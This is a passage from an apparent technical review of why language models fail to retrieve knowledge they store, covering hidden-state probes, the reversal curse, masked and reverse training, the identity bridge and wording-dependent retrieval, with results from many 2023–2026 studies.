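Ding and Zhang also tried to change the answers. Shifting Qwen2.5-7B's states along a direction associated with the correct answer changed its accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole state at a late layer with the state from a matched commonsense item corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers. But the new state came from a different prompt and may have contained that prompt's answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the information in the original state could have produced the right answer.

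Some wrong answers may have a simpler cause. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how the wording of a problem affects the answers of Qwen models. It separates a model's default tendency to say yes, δ, from the signal that depends on the particular problem, *s*. For problems about what is in front of or behind what, δ was 1.58 and *s* was 0.63. If the two simply add, the score in favour of "yes" is

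$$\delta + s = 2.21 \ \text{ when "yes" is correct}, \qquad \delta - s = 0.95 \ \text{ when "no" is correct}$$

Both scores are positive, so the model answers yes either way. But the score is higher when yes is correct, so anyone who could see the probabilities could compare them to recover the correct answer. In such cases, the answer draws on the right information, but too weakly to overcome the bias.

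The same study copied late-layer states from one wording of a problem into an equivalent wording that the model had answered differently. The model then often gave the same answer as it had for the first wording. This suggests that the final layers carry the difference between the answers, but doesn't rule out errors in how the model represented the problem earlier. The experiments covered one family of models and mostly short chains of reasoning.

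### Facts that a model recognizes but doesn't produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden knowledge of facts stored in the weights. They define a model's knowledge of a question *q* by how well a score *S* separates correct answers from plausible incorrect ones:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

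The set Ω contains every pairing of a correct answer *a* with an incorrect answer *ã*, and $K_q$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. With two ways of writing the correct answer and three wrong answers, there are six pairs. If the correct answer scores higher in five of them, $K_q$ is about 0.83.

The definition allows external scores, which use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, and internal scores, which can use its hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a significantly higher average *K* than any external one. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would generate "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Their internal score came from a linear probe trained to judge whether an answer was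 correct, using the model's hidden states for the question and answer.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The internal score beat every external score in all three models, with an average relative gap of 40%. For example, the gap would be 40% if the internal score ordered 70% of pairs correctly and the external score ordered 50% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

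In 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms, compared with the answer the model gives when it always chooses the most probable next token. A further 40% improvement would have been possible if the samples had included the correct answers that the probe could identify.

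These results show that a probe can often recognize an answer that the model doesn't produce. Recognizing an answer is easier than producing one, because the answer is already given. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions about the same four kinds of fact, while the external scores had no such training. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what the probe learned about judging such answers. The definition also requires an internal score to beat every possible external score, but an experiment can test only a few.

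### What other classifiers can learn

A fairer test gives the same training to a classifier without access to the hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained a classifier to predict errors from five kinds of information, including the prompt, the text of the answer, its token probabilities and the model's consistency across repeated samples. Adding the hidden states raised AUC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gain for Llama was 0.039 when the classifier was also given the model's full response.

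On an open-ended task, in which the models had to name entries in cybersecurity catalogues, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. There was almost no room for improvement, since for Qwen the entry named was enough to predict errors with an AUC of 0.983. The small gains therefore don't mean that the hidden states contained little information. The multiple-choice results are a better guide, and they show a real but modest gain.

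Other comparisons find that much of what probes detect is also available from the model's output. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) reports that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probes' signal across 14 models. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes.

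A probe's advantage over a classifier that reads only the text can depend on how capable that classifier is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested predictions of whether a model's eventual answer would be correct, made 48 tokens into its written reasoning, in cases where it had not yet stated an answer. A probe on the hidden states had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies. But the probe did not beat a language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the visible text.

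In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) used another model's hidden states as a control. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or the other model's. On standard tests, a model's own states gave no advantage. They suspect this is because different models tend to get the same questions right, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing easy questions without detecting what a particular model knows.

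There is also less reason to expect a model to represent whether its answers are correct than to represent its own decisions, a distinction made in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026). A model's hidden states produce its refusals, so they must contain something that determines whether it refuses, but whether an answer is true also depends on the world. In that study, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. When an error draws on real associations with the subject, the states largely overlap with those for correct answers.

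Word associations alone are sometimes enough to produce the results of probing experiments. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated several well-known probing experiments with static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. Averages of these vectors distinguished descriptions of pain from similar sentences with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. They also explained 50% to 59% of the variation in the coordinates of places. Llama-2's hidden states predicted coordinates considerably better, but static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles matched Llama-2-7B at predicting the year a historical figure died.

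This objection applies mainly to probes for general facts and can't explain how Feng and colleagues recovered who lives where. "Carol lives in Italy. Samuel lives in Japan" contains the same words as "Carol lives in Japan. Samuel lives in Italy", so an average of fixed word vectors is the same for both. When Feng and colleagues replaced their 50 dimensions with random ones, the probes never recovered all six facts from a text.

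### Whether readable information affects the answer

Even a probe that beats every other classifier may rely on information that the model doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this in Gemma-2-9B after instructing it to answer true/false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break a truth probe into features, and compared these with the features that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 features of each kind had only 12 in common.

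Turning off features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on the number of features. Turning off features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and turning off random features changed 1%. The difference was smaller when the researchers chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the rest (12.2% compared with 8.5%). Turning off the shared features also didn't make the model more truthful. In one test, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct, and 4 changed the other way. The probe's signal was connected to the answer, but its weights poorly predicted which features affected the answer.

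Conversely, hidden states can strongly affect a model's answers even when a probe predicts little from them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patched hidden states from a model's written reasoning into runs where it had to answer directly, and trained probes to predict which states would produce a correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B's weakest probe had an AUC of 0.52, close to chance, but directions built from the same states raised the model's accuracy on that task to 86%, above its accuracy with written reasoning.

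Patching can also find useful information in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) found that nearly every failed run contained at least one state that produced the correct answer when patched in. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the model itself produced the answer. But the researchers tried many positions and layers, so some attempts could have succeeded by chance. States that produced the correct answer were also much sparser in failed runs than in successful ones, so most states in a failed run may still not produce it.

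### Separating unused information from the probe's own work

Suppose a text says that Carol lives in Italy and Samuel in Japan. Asked where Carol lives, the model answers Japan, but a probe finds a link between Carol and Italy. To show that the model formed this link while reading, the probe must use only states from before the question. The probes of Feng and colleagues meet this condition, but those of Lu and colleagues and of Ding and Zhang do not.

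The test should also include texts with the countries swapped, so that recognizing the words is not enough. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* uses a similar control. A model reads about an ant's moves on a grid and judges a statement about where the ant ended up. The false statements used the true end positions of other paths, and a classifier given only the statement was right exactly half the time.

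Researchers should then compare the probe with a classifier that reads the text, one that uses the model's output probabilities, and the same probe applied to another model's states, all trained on the same examples. It also helps to train the probe on the word vectors from before the first layer. In Liu's experiment, this comparison showed that the decoder was tracking people and objects itself. Comparing a probe only with chance can mislead. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe for the option that a model had not chosen scored 0.020, while a simple classifier using the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. A later check found that the probe had been insensitive to the labels it needed to distinguish, so its failure did not show that the information was absent.

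Finally, researchers need to change the information and see whether the wrong answer changes. They could swap the part of the state that links Carol and Samuel to their countries, as Feng and colleagues did with neutral texts. If the model's answer about Carol changes, that answer depended on the link, and the error arose in how the model used it. If the answer stays the same, but the same swap changes answers that the model normally gets right, then the link was present in a usable form, but the model did not use it for this answer. The gender-bias texts would suit this test well because the model answers questions about them wrongly without being instructed to.

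## The reversal curse: facts learned in one direction only

A model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" may correctly answer whom Plato taught but fail to answer who taught Aristotle. Researchers call this the reversal curse. A language model that has learned a fact in the order "A is B" often fails when given B and asked for A. This is the clearest example of the fourth kind of disconnect described at the start, in which only some questions retrieve the stored information. The failure also goes further than those in the previous section, where a probe could often identify a correct answer that the model didn't give. With a reversed question, even the model's probabilities may show no sign that it was trained on the fact.

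### The original experiments

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", so that a model could not have learned the facts already. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on three sets of 30 such facts, with many paraphrases of each. In one set the name always came before the description, and in another the description always came first. The third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be stated either way.

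The largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) did well only in the direction it was trained on. When the training text put the description before the name, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time and the right description for a name 0.1% of the time. When the text put the name first, the model gave the exact description for a name 50.0% of the time and never gave the right name for a description.

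A model could answer wrongly and still have learned a weak association, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the correct name and a random name from the training data. In 12 training runs with four sizes of GPT-3, they found no significant difference. Larger models, more paraphrases and different training settings didn't help either.

They then asked GPT-4 about real people. It correctly named a parent in 79% of requests about 1,000 popular celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they gave it the parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The contrast is larger than these figures suggest, because the 33% covers only the 1,573 pairs that GPT-4 had itself supplied by correctly naming the parent.

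The celebrity test is weaker evidence about the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training data mentioned each pair in each order. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid answering questions about private individuals, though Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry. Berglund and colleagues suspect that web text rarely mentions Mary Lee Pfeiffer before her son. Well-known facts probably appear in both orders in large training sets, which hides the problem.

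### Newer models

The failure has persisted in later models. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned five open models on facts stated in one direction and tested them in both. Three of the models write from left to right. The other two, LLaDA and Dream, are masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. T-REx is a collection of general facts.

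| Model | T-REx, trained direction | T-REx, reversed | Learned parent → child, asked for the parent | Learned child → parent, asked for the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 92.3 | 81.5 | 48.3 | 43.7 |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 83.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 54.0 |

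Qwen-3.5-4B, a recent model designed for reasoning, did no better than the older ones. But the test limited answers to 32 tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. With more room, a model might list likely parents, recall the children of each in the direction it had learned, and stop at a match. That would get around the reversal curse without removing it, and would work only if the list included the right parent. All five models are also small by the standards of 2026.

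### The same sentence in the prompt

The failure largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 prompts containing three worked examples, then a statement about an invented celebrity in one order and a question asking for it in the reverse order. GPT-3 scored 100% at almost every size, and the smallest version, with 350 million parameters, scored at least 96.7%.

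A model must still learn how to reverse statements given in context. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested sentence completions about fathers and sons without fine-tuning the models on the facts. GPT-2 strongly preferred the wrong name when the completion reversed a statement in the prompt. The larger Mistral-7B mostly did not have this problem.

To compare fine-tuning and prompting fairly, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information both ways. They either fine-tuned it on the whole 2023 dataset of invented celebrities or pasted that dataset into the prompt, then had it choose the correct name from four options. With the dataset in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, which is worse than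 guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce during training, regardless of the description. Its score therefore reflects a bias towards those names as well as a missing association between description and name.

The contrast was smaller with made-up words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". It was also smaller when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. After training on articles about an invented hierarchy of categories, Gemini did somewhat better than chance on reversed questions. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may have used other facts to answer them. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can connect eagles with birds through their wings, without reversing the first statement.

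A second paper by an overlapping team, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, separates the abilities involved:

| Where the model has "Plato taught Aristotle" | "Who did Plato teach?" | "Who taught Aristotle?" |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | answers correctly | answers correctly |
| Only in past training | answers correctly | usually fails |

The model passes the three easier tests, so it has stored the fact and can reverse such a fact when given one. It fails only when it has to reverse the fact from memory. The paper's title refers to experiments from the 1920s onwards in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze. When they later became hungry, they ran straight to food they had previously ignored. They had learned something they had no use for at the time, which is what the fourth test requires of a model.

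In a controlled test, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities, along with the reversals of all but 200 of these facts. The models scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals, even though they had been trained on the other 99% of the facts in both directions. The failure therefore can't be due to too few examples of reversal in the training data.

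They tested retrieval as a remedy by placing the training document with the relevant fact back in the model's prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. The model then answered the missing reversals very well. Irrelevant documents alone gave little benefit. With retrieval, accuracy was only about 12% when the training data contained no documents that stated a fact in both directions, from which a model could learn to use the information in its prompt. The researchers also ensured that the right document was always retrieved, whereas a real system would have to find it from a question that mentions only Aristotle.

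When a language model processes "Plato taught Aristotle", whether in training or in a prompt, its hidden state at "Aristotle" can link him to Plato. But training leaves behind only a change in the weights, which comes from the model's error in predicting "Aristotle" after "Plato taught".

In the box task, the model leaves the work until the question arrives, but it can't do this with facts learned in training because it has no text to go back to. Repetition in training also doesn't help the way it does in a prompt. Training on 30 paraphrases of each fact in one order didn't improve performance in the other order.

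### A lookup matrix with two entities

A very simple model shows why the change in the weights runs in one direction. Suppose the model is nothing but a table of scores, with a column for each name it can read and a row for each name it can predict. Let A be Plato and B be Aristotle, and let $Y_{B,A}$ be the score for predicting Aristotle after reading Plato. The model turns the scores in a column into probabilities:

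$$p(B\mid A) = \frac{e^{Y_{B,A}}}{e^{Y_{A,A}}+e^{Y_{B,A}}}$$

Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" reduces the loss $L = -\log p(B\mid A)$. Each training step moves every score against the slope of the loss with respect to that score, and the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{B,A}} = -\big(1-p(B\mid A)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{A,A}} = p(A\mid A), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{A,B}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{B,B}} = 0$$

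The last two slopes are zero because the loss doesn't contain those scores. If all four scores start at zero and the step size is 1, one step gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} Y_{A,A} & Y_{A,B}\\ Y_{B,A} & Y_{B,B}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The probability of Aristotle after Plato rises from 0.5 to 0.73, while the probability of Plato after Aristotle stays at 0.5, which is chance with two names. Further steps will not change it. Berglund and colleagues had sketched the same idea in words, calling the update "myopic" because it depends on predicting B from A and not on any future need to predict A from B.

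Jeon and colleagues prove the result for a vocabulary of any size. With continued training, the forward probability approaches 1 while the reverse probability stays at the level of a random guess. Their proof adapts an earlier one from *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024), which showed that the weight from A to B grows as a one-layer transformer trains, but the weight from B to A does not.

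In a real transformer, the scores come from weights that many names share, so a training step that changes one score can change others. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyzes a one-layer model whose scores come from the product of two trained matrices. After training in one direction, this model also gives every candidate answer to a reversed question the same score, so the curse is not just a result of treating the scores as independent.

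The table leaves out the relation between the names. As *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) points out, a question can use the inverse relation without reversing the order of the names. After training on "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" still goes from A to B, while "Who is the father of B?" goes from B to A. The lookup matrix explains failures on the second question, but a failure on the first would mean the model hasn't connected "father" with "son".

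### Why models don't learn the general rule

Models see many facts in both orders, so they could in principle learn the general rule that if X taught Y, then Y's teacher is X, and apply it to new facts. A table with a separate cell for each pair of names cannot form such a rule. Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that a transformer has the means to do better. (They are not the Wang and Sun who wrote *Unable to Forget*.)

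Researchers trained standard transformers on facts in which a single learnable vector stood for each person or relation, so the network had no names to decode. The training data gave both directions for one group of entities and only one direction for another, and the networks were then tested on the missing direction. They scored between 0.81 and 0.98 in mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank. A model that always ranks the correct answer first scores 1, and always ranking it second gives 0.5. The left-to-right design therefore doesn't make reversal impossible to learn.

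Wang and Sun offer two hypotheses about why models fail with ordinary names. The first is that models represent the same concept inconsistently. A model forms a representation of Plato in its lower layers when it reads his name, and another in its upper layers when it is about to produce his name as an answer. If the two are not linked, what the model learns about Plato as a subject has no effect on Plato as a possible answer, and the model treats a fact and its reverse as unrelated.

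The second hypothesis is that representations of different concepts are entangled during training. Suppose a layer recognizes two names with activations α and β and produces the representations *a* and *b*. After a training step of size η, the first representation changes by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha^\top\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

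The first term is the intended correction. The second is a correction meant for *b* that also affects *a*, and it grows with the overlap between the two sets of activations. Corrections for Tom Smith and Tom Stone would interfere with each other only because they share a first name.

To test this, Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-part name and varied how many entities shared each part. They used a modified network that predicts the next concept's representation instead of its name, so it doesn't need to move between the two kinds of representation. The network learned to reverse facts, as the first hypothesis predicts, but did worse as more entities shared parts of their names, as the second predicts. The design works only because the researchers specified where in the network's layers each concept's representation is located, which nobody knows in advance for an ordinary model.

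The results of the latent learning experiments are hard to reconcile with these findings. There too, each entity was a single token and the training data showed nearly every fact in both directions, yet the models almost never reversed the facts shown in only one. Wang and Sun used more entities and trained for 3 million steps. They also reported the best score on the test questions at any point in training, which makes their figures optimistic. One of these differences may explain the conflict, but representing each entity as a single token does not guarantee that a model learns the rule.

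### Training on reversed and masked text

The most direct remedy is to train on the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every training text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order, keeping chosen stretches such as names intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write rephrasings and reversals of each training sentence and added these to the training data. Gemini then did about as well on the invented celebrities as it had with the dataset in its prompt. Both methods fill the empty cell $Y_{A,B}$ directly. The second also requires someone to decide during training which implications will matter later.

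Another approach is to hide words and train the model to restore them. If "Plato" is missing from "___ taught Aristotle", the model has to predict A from B, which again raises $Y_{A,B}$. This may explain why, in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling gaps in text, got about 80% right on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. A fine-tuning method that lets Llama use words on both sides of a gap raised its accuracy by about 70 points.

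Masked diffusion models learn in a similar way, but Jeon and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain their success. The gap comes before "Aristotle" in the training sentence but after it in a reversed question such as "Aristotle's teacher was ___", so a model could learn to fill the first gap and still fail on the second.

In their one-layer model, the word B at position *j* adds the following amount to the score for answer A at a gap in position *i*:

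$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from the gap to B, and $Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly B suggests A. With the position encodings in most current models, word order affects only $\alpha_{i,j}$. Both sentences therefore use the same $Y_{A,B}$, so training on the first also helps the model fill the gap in the second, provided that the gap still attends to B when the order changes.

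They tested this by changing the position encoding in a small diffusion model. All versions learned at least 98% of pairs in the trained order. Reverse-order accuracy was 11.5% when the encoding also mixed position into the stored evidence, 43.1% with RoPE, the encoding most current models use, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which keeps attention most similar in both orders. A left-to-right model of the same kind scored 0%. In LLaDA, the probability of the correct reversed answer rose steadily while the model was being trained only on the forward direction, as the theory predicts.

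The proofs cover one layer, and the small model's data contained pairs of unrelated letters. The theory explains how evidence learned in one order remains usable in the other, but not how a model learns that "was taught by" is the inverse of "taught".

### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues looked for a remedy that doesn't require reversed sentences or a different kind of training. They added sentences with no new information, like "The name of Alice is Alice", to facts like "Alice's husband is Bob". They call these added sentences an identity bridge.

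In a simplified version of their argument, the columns of a table again stand for the name the model reads (Alice, then Bob) and the rows for the name it predicts. The fact about the husband requires a high score in the lower left cell, and the identity sentences require high scores on the diagonal. Nothing in the training data concerns the upper right cell, which holds the score for predicting Alice after Bob. Compare leaving it empty with filling it:

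$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Under their assumptions, training tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of complexity that is low when the rows resemble each other. The nuclear norm is 2.24 for the first matrix and 2 for the second, so training fills the empty cell. After "Bob", Alice and Bob then have equal scores, and the word "wife" or "husband" determines which scores higher. The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" and "husband" as exact opposites, which idealizes what earlier training might have taught it.

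In practice, Llama-3.2-1B never learned the reversed facts when fine-tuned on the plain version of the bridge. About 60% of the time it answered that Bob's wife was Bob, because it had learned to copy the name in the question. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from almost zero to about 50% only after Ma and colleagues rephrased the sentence about Alice as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated the forward facts six times.

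Accuracy was close to 100% when single-token numbers replaced the names, but fell to 10% with three-token names. *DiffER* (2026) describes a related problem in diffusion models, which sometimes treat the parts of a name such as "Harry Potter" as separate items and produce partly wrong names. The proofs don't cover the difficulty with multi-token names because they treat every entity as a single symbol.

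### What a repaired answer shows

A model that has overcome the reversal curse can answer both "Who did Plato teach?" and "Who taught Aristotle?", but it may not use a single representation of the fact to answer both. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models for such a representation and found little evidence of one.

They compared two kinds of masked training. In the first, a model without a causal mask fills gaps in a sentence. In the second, a left-to-right model reads a sentence with gaps and learns to predict the complete sentence that follows. They fine-tuned BERT-Large the first way and Gemma-3-4B the second for made-up words and invented celebrities, and trained small models from scratch for the facts from the latent learning experiments. The training data included many facts in both directions, but the tested facts appeared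 only as "A > B", where ">" stands for the relation. They then gave the model B and asked for A, which they call the source.

| Facts | Filling gaps | Left to right, with a masked copy | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Made-up words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column, which is the most informative, shows what happened when the researchers repeated the training without ever hiding A, so the model never had to predict A from its surroundings. The model could still see A and B together and had to restore the other parts of the sentence, but it answered no reversed questions correctly. Seeing both names together is evidently not what enables the model to answer reversed questions.

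Coda-Forno and colleagues varied which parts of the simple facts they hid. Hiding the source some of the time was nearly enough for the left-to-right model, but the gap-filling model succeeded reliably only when they hid both the source and the target. In another test, they never hid B during training, then asked for it in the order the model had trained on ("A > ___"), and accuracy was again 0%. The model had used B in every training example to predict other words but had never learned to produce it.

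The identity bridge is consistent with this finding, because "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" has Alice as its answer. But no sentence in that training data gives Bob and has Alice as the answer. So a model may need practice producing the source, but not necessarily producing it from the target.

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined how the repaired models store the two directions by recording internal activations at the point where the model answers. They measured the distance between the activations for a fact and its reverse, averaged over 20 facts. If the model had one representation of the fact, the activations should be close together. They were far apart, and in the gap-filling model, the reverse was about as distant from the original fact as an unrelated fact was.

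Two distant representations could still be systematically related. Older work on word vectors found that the step from "man" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "queen", and a model might likewise have a standard step from any fact to its reverse. To test this, the researchers subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the original, did the same with pairs of different facts, and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of difference apart. In the left-to-right model, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the gap-filling model, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts that shared a source. The distance and probe results conflict on which model groups facts more strongly by subject, but neither shows a special link between a fact and its reverse.

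The repaired models had learned more than that two names go together. If they had learned only that, then after training on "femp are more dangerous than glon" they should also have completed "glon are more dangerous than ___" with "femp", which would be false, but they never did.

The lookup matrix shows how a model can pass all these tests without a shared representation. Masked training sometimes hides one name and sometimes the other, so it can fill $Y_{B,A}$ and $Y_{A,B}$ separately, and the model then answers the two questions correctly from different entries. This is compatible with the theory of Jeon and colleagues, even though they describe storage as shared. Their two sentences share the single entry for predicting A from B, which the model can use with the gap on either side. Predicting B from A uses another entry.

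The difference matters when a fact changes. If Alice marries Carl and further training updates only the answer to "Who is Alice's husband?", a model with two entries may still answer that Bob's wife is Alice. Berglund and colleagues cite consistent evidence from research on editing facts in models' weights, where a method changed a fact in one direction but not the other.

The evidence for two entries is still indirect. The probe could detect only linear structure, and Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear mapping might connect the two directions. They also measured activations without changing them, so they don't know which ones the answers depend on. A more decisive experiment would retrain a repaired model on a new version of a fact in one direction, then test it in the other. If the answer in the other direction changed too, the two directions would have to share something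 the probe missed.

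## Facts that can be retrieved through one wording and not another

A model can fail to retrieve a fact when the wording of a request changes, even if the request still runs in the direction in which the model learned the fact. The reversal curse, by contrast, affects requests that run against that direction. After training on "The capital of X is Y", a model may produce Y after "The capital of X is" but not after the bulleted-list entry "- Capital of X:". Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, call these different ways of asking for the same fact "request forms".

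When a model can retrieve a fact through one wording but not another, it may either have learned the fact too weakly to produce it in an unfamiliar setting or have learned it well without learning to answer that kind of request. Ordinary fine-tuning can't separate these explanations, because the model learns the fact and its wording from the same sentences.

### Learning the request form before the fact

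Jang and colleagues separated them by training in two stages. In most of their experiments, they trained Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, on the capitals of made-up countries. In the first stage, two copies of the model learned the same 1,000 facts from equal amounts of text. One copy saw only statements ("The capital of A is B."). The other saw each fact in five forms: that statement, "Capital of A: B.", "Name the capital of A: B.", a question with its answer, and a short dialogue.

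In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. Any difference in how well they later retrieve these facts must therefore come from the first stage, which contained none of them. The table shows how often each copy gave the right capital when tested on 300 of the new facts, averaged over eight training runs.

| Prompt | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
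|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Both copies score close to 100% on the first prompt, but their accuracy could be this similar despite a difference in how firmly they learned the facts. Jang and colleagues therefore also compared probabilities. After the trained wording, the surprisal of the correct answer's first token differed by only 0.043 nats between the copies, which was within the noise. If weak learning were the problem, longer training would probably have helped at least somewhat, but four times as many updates on the new facts left the statement-only copy at 0.0% on the list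 prompt in every run.

The learned skill is less general than the 97.7% figure suggests. "- Capital of X:" is one of the forms from the first stage with a dash in front, and "The capital of X:" is almost the same as the end of "Name the capital of X:". Accuracy stayed low on "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share no pair of adjacent tokens with the earlier forms. The model learned to answer after particular endings rather than to answer any reasonable request for a capital.

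### What the earlier training has to contain

The facts in the first stage don't need to be true, or even about capitals. When the first stage paired every country with another country's capital, accuracy on the list prompt and "The capital of X:" later averaged 68.1%. It averaged 1.2% after statements alone, 94.4% after training on currencies, and 98.5% after correct facts in five forms. These comparisons are rough because the wrong-answer and currency sets used fewer request forms and different amounts of text, but neither set could have taught the model the new capitals.

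Presenting 5% of the new facts in the five forms during the second stage also helped. Accuracy on the list prompt rose from 0.0% to 38.1% for facts that appeared only as statements. When the same 5% were instead reworded as other kinds of statement, accuracy was only 0.3%.

Retrieval depended mostly on the last few words of the prompt. Changing the ending of the list prompt from a colon to "is" raised the statement-only copy's accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%. Across a wider set of prompts, average accuracy was 2% when only the final token matched the training sentence, 42% when two did, 59% when three did and 97% when four did. The word "capital" also mattered. "The capital in X is" scored 89.1%, while "The chief city in X is" scored 8.5%. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt made little difference.

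### Replacing the state before the answer

These results led Jang and colleagues to examine the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which they call the context state. In the statement-only copy, they replaced this state for "- Capital of X:" with the one from "The capital of X is", and accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement lowered accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Accuracy did not recover when they used a random vector of the same size or replaced the state at the country's name instead.

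The model must already have stored the capital of X, and the copied state let the model retrieve it. At layer 4, a state from a prompt about a different country gave 95.1%, and one from a prompt about a currency gave 94.6%. Neither state contains the capital of X, so the answer can't simply have come with the copied state, as it might have in the experiment on causal direction.

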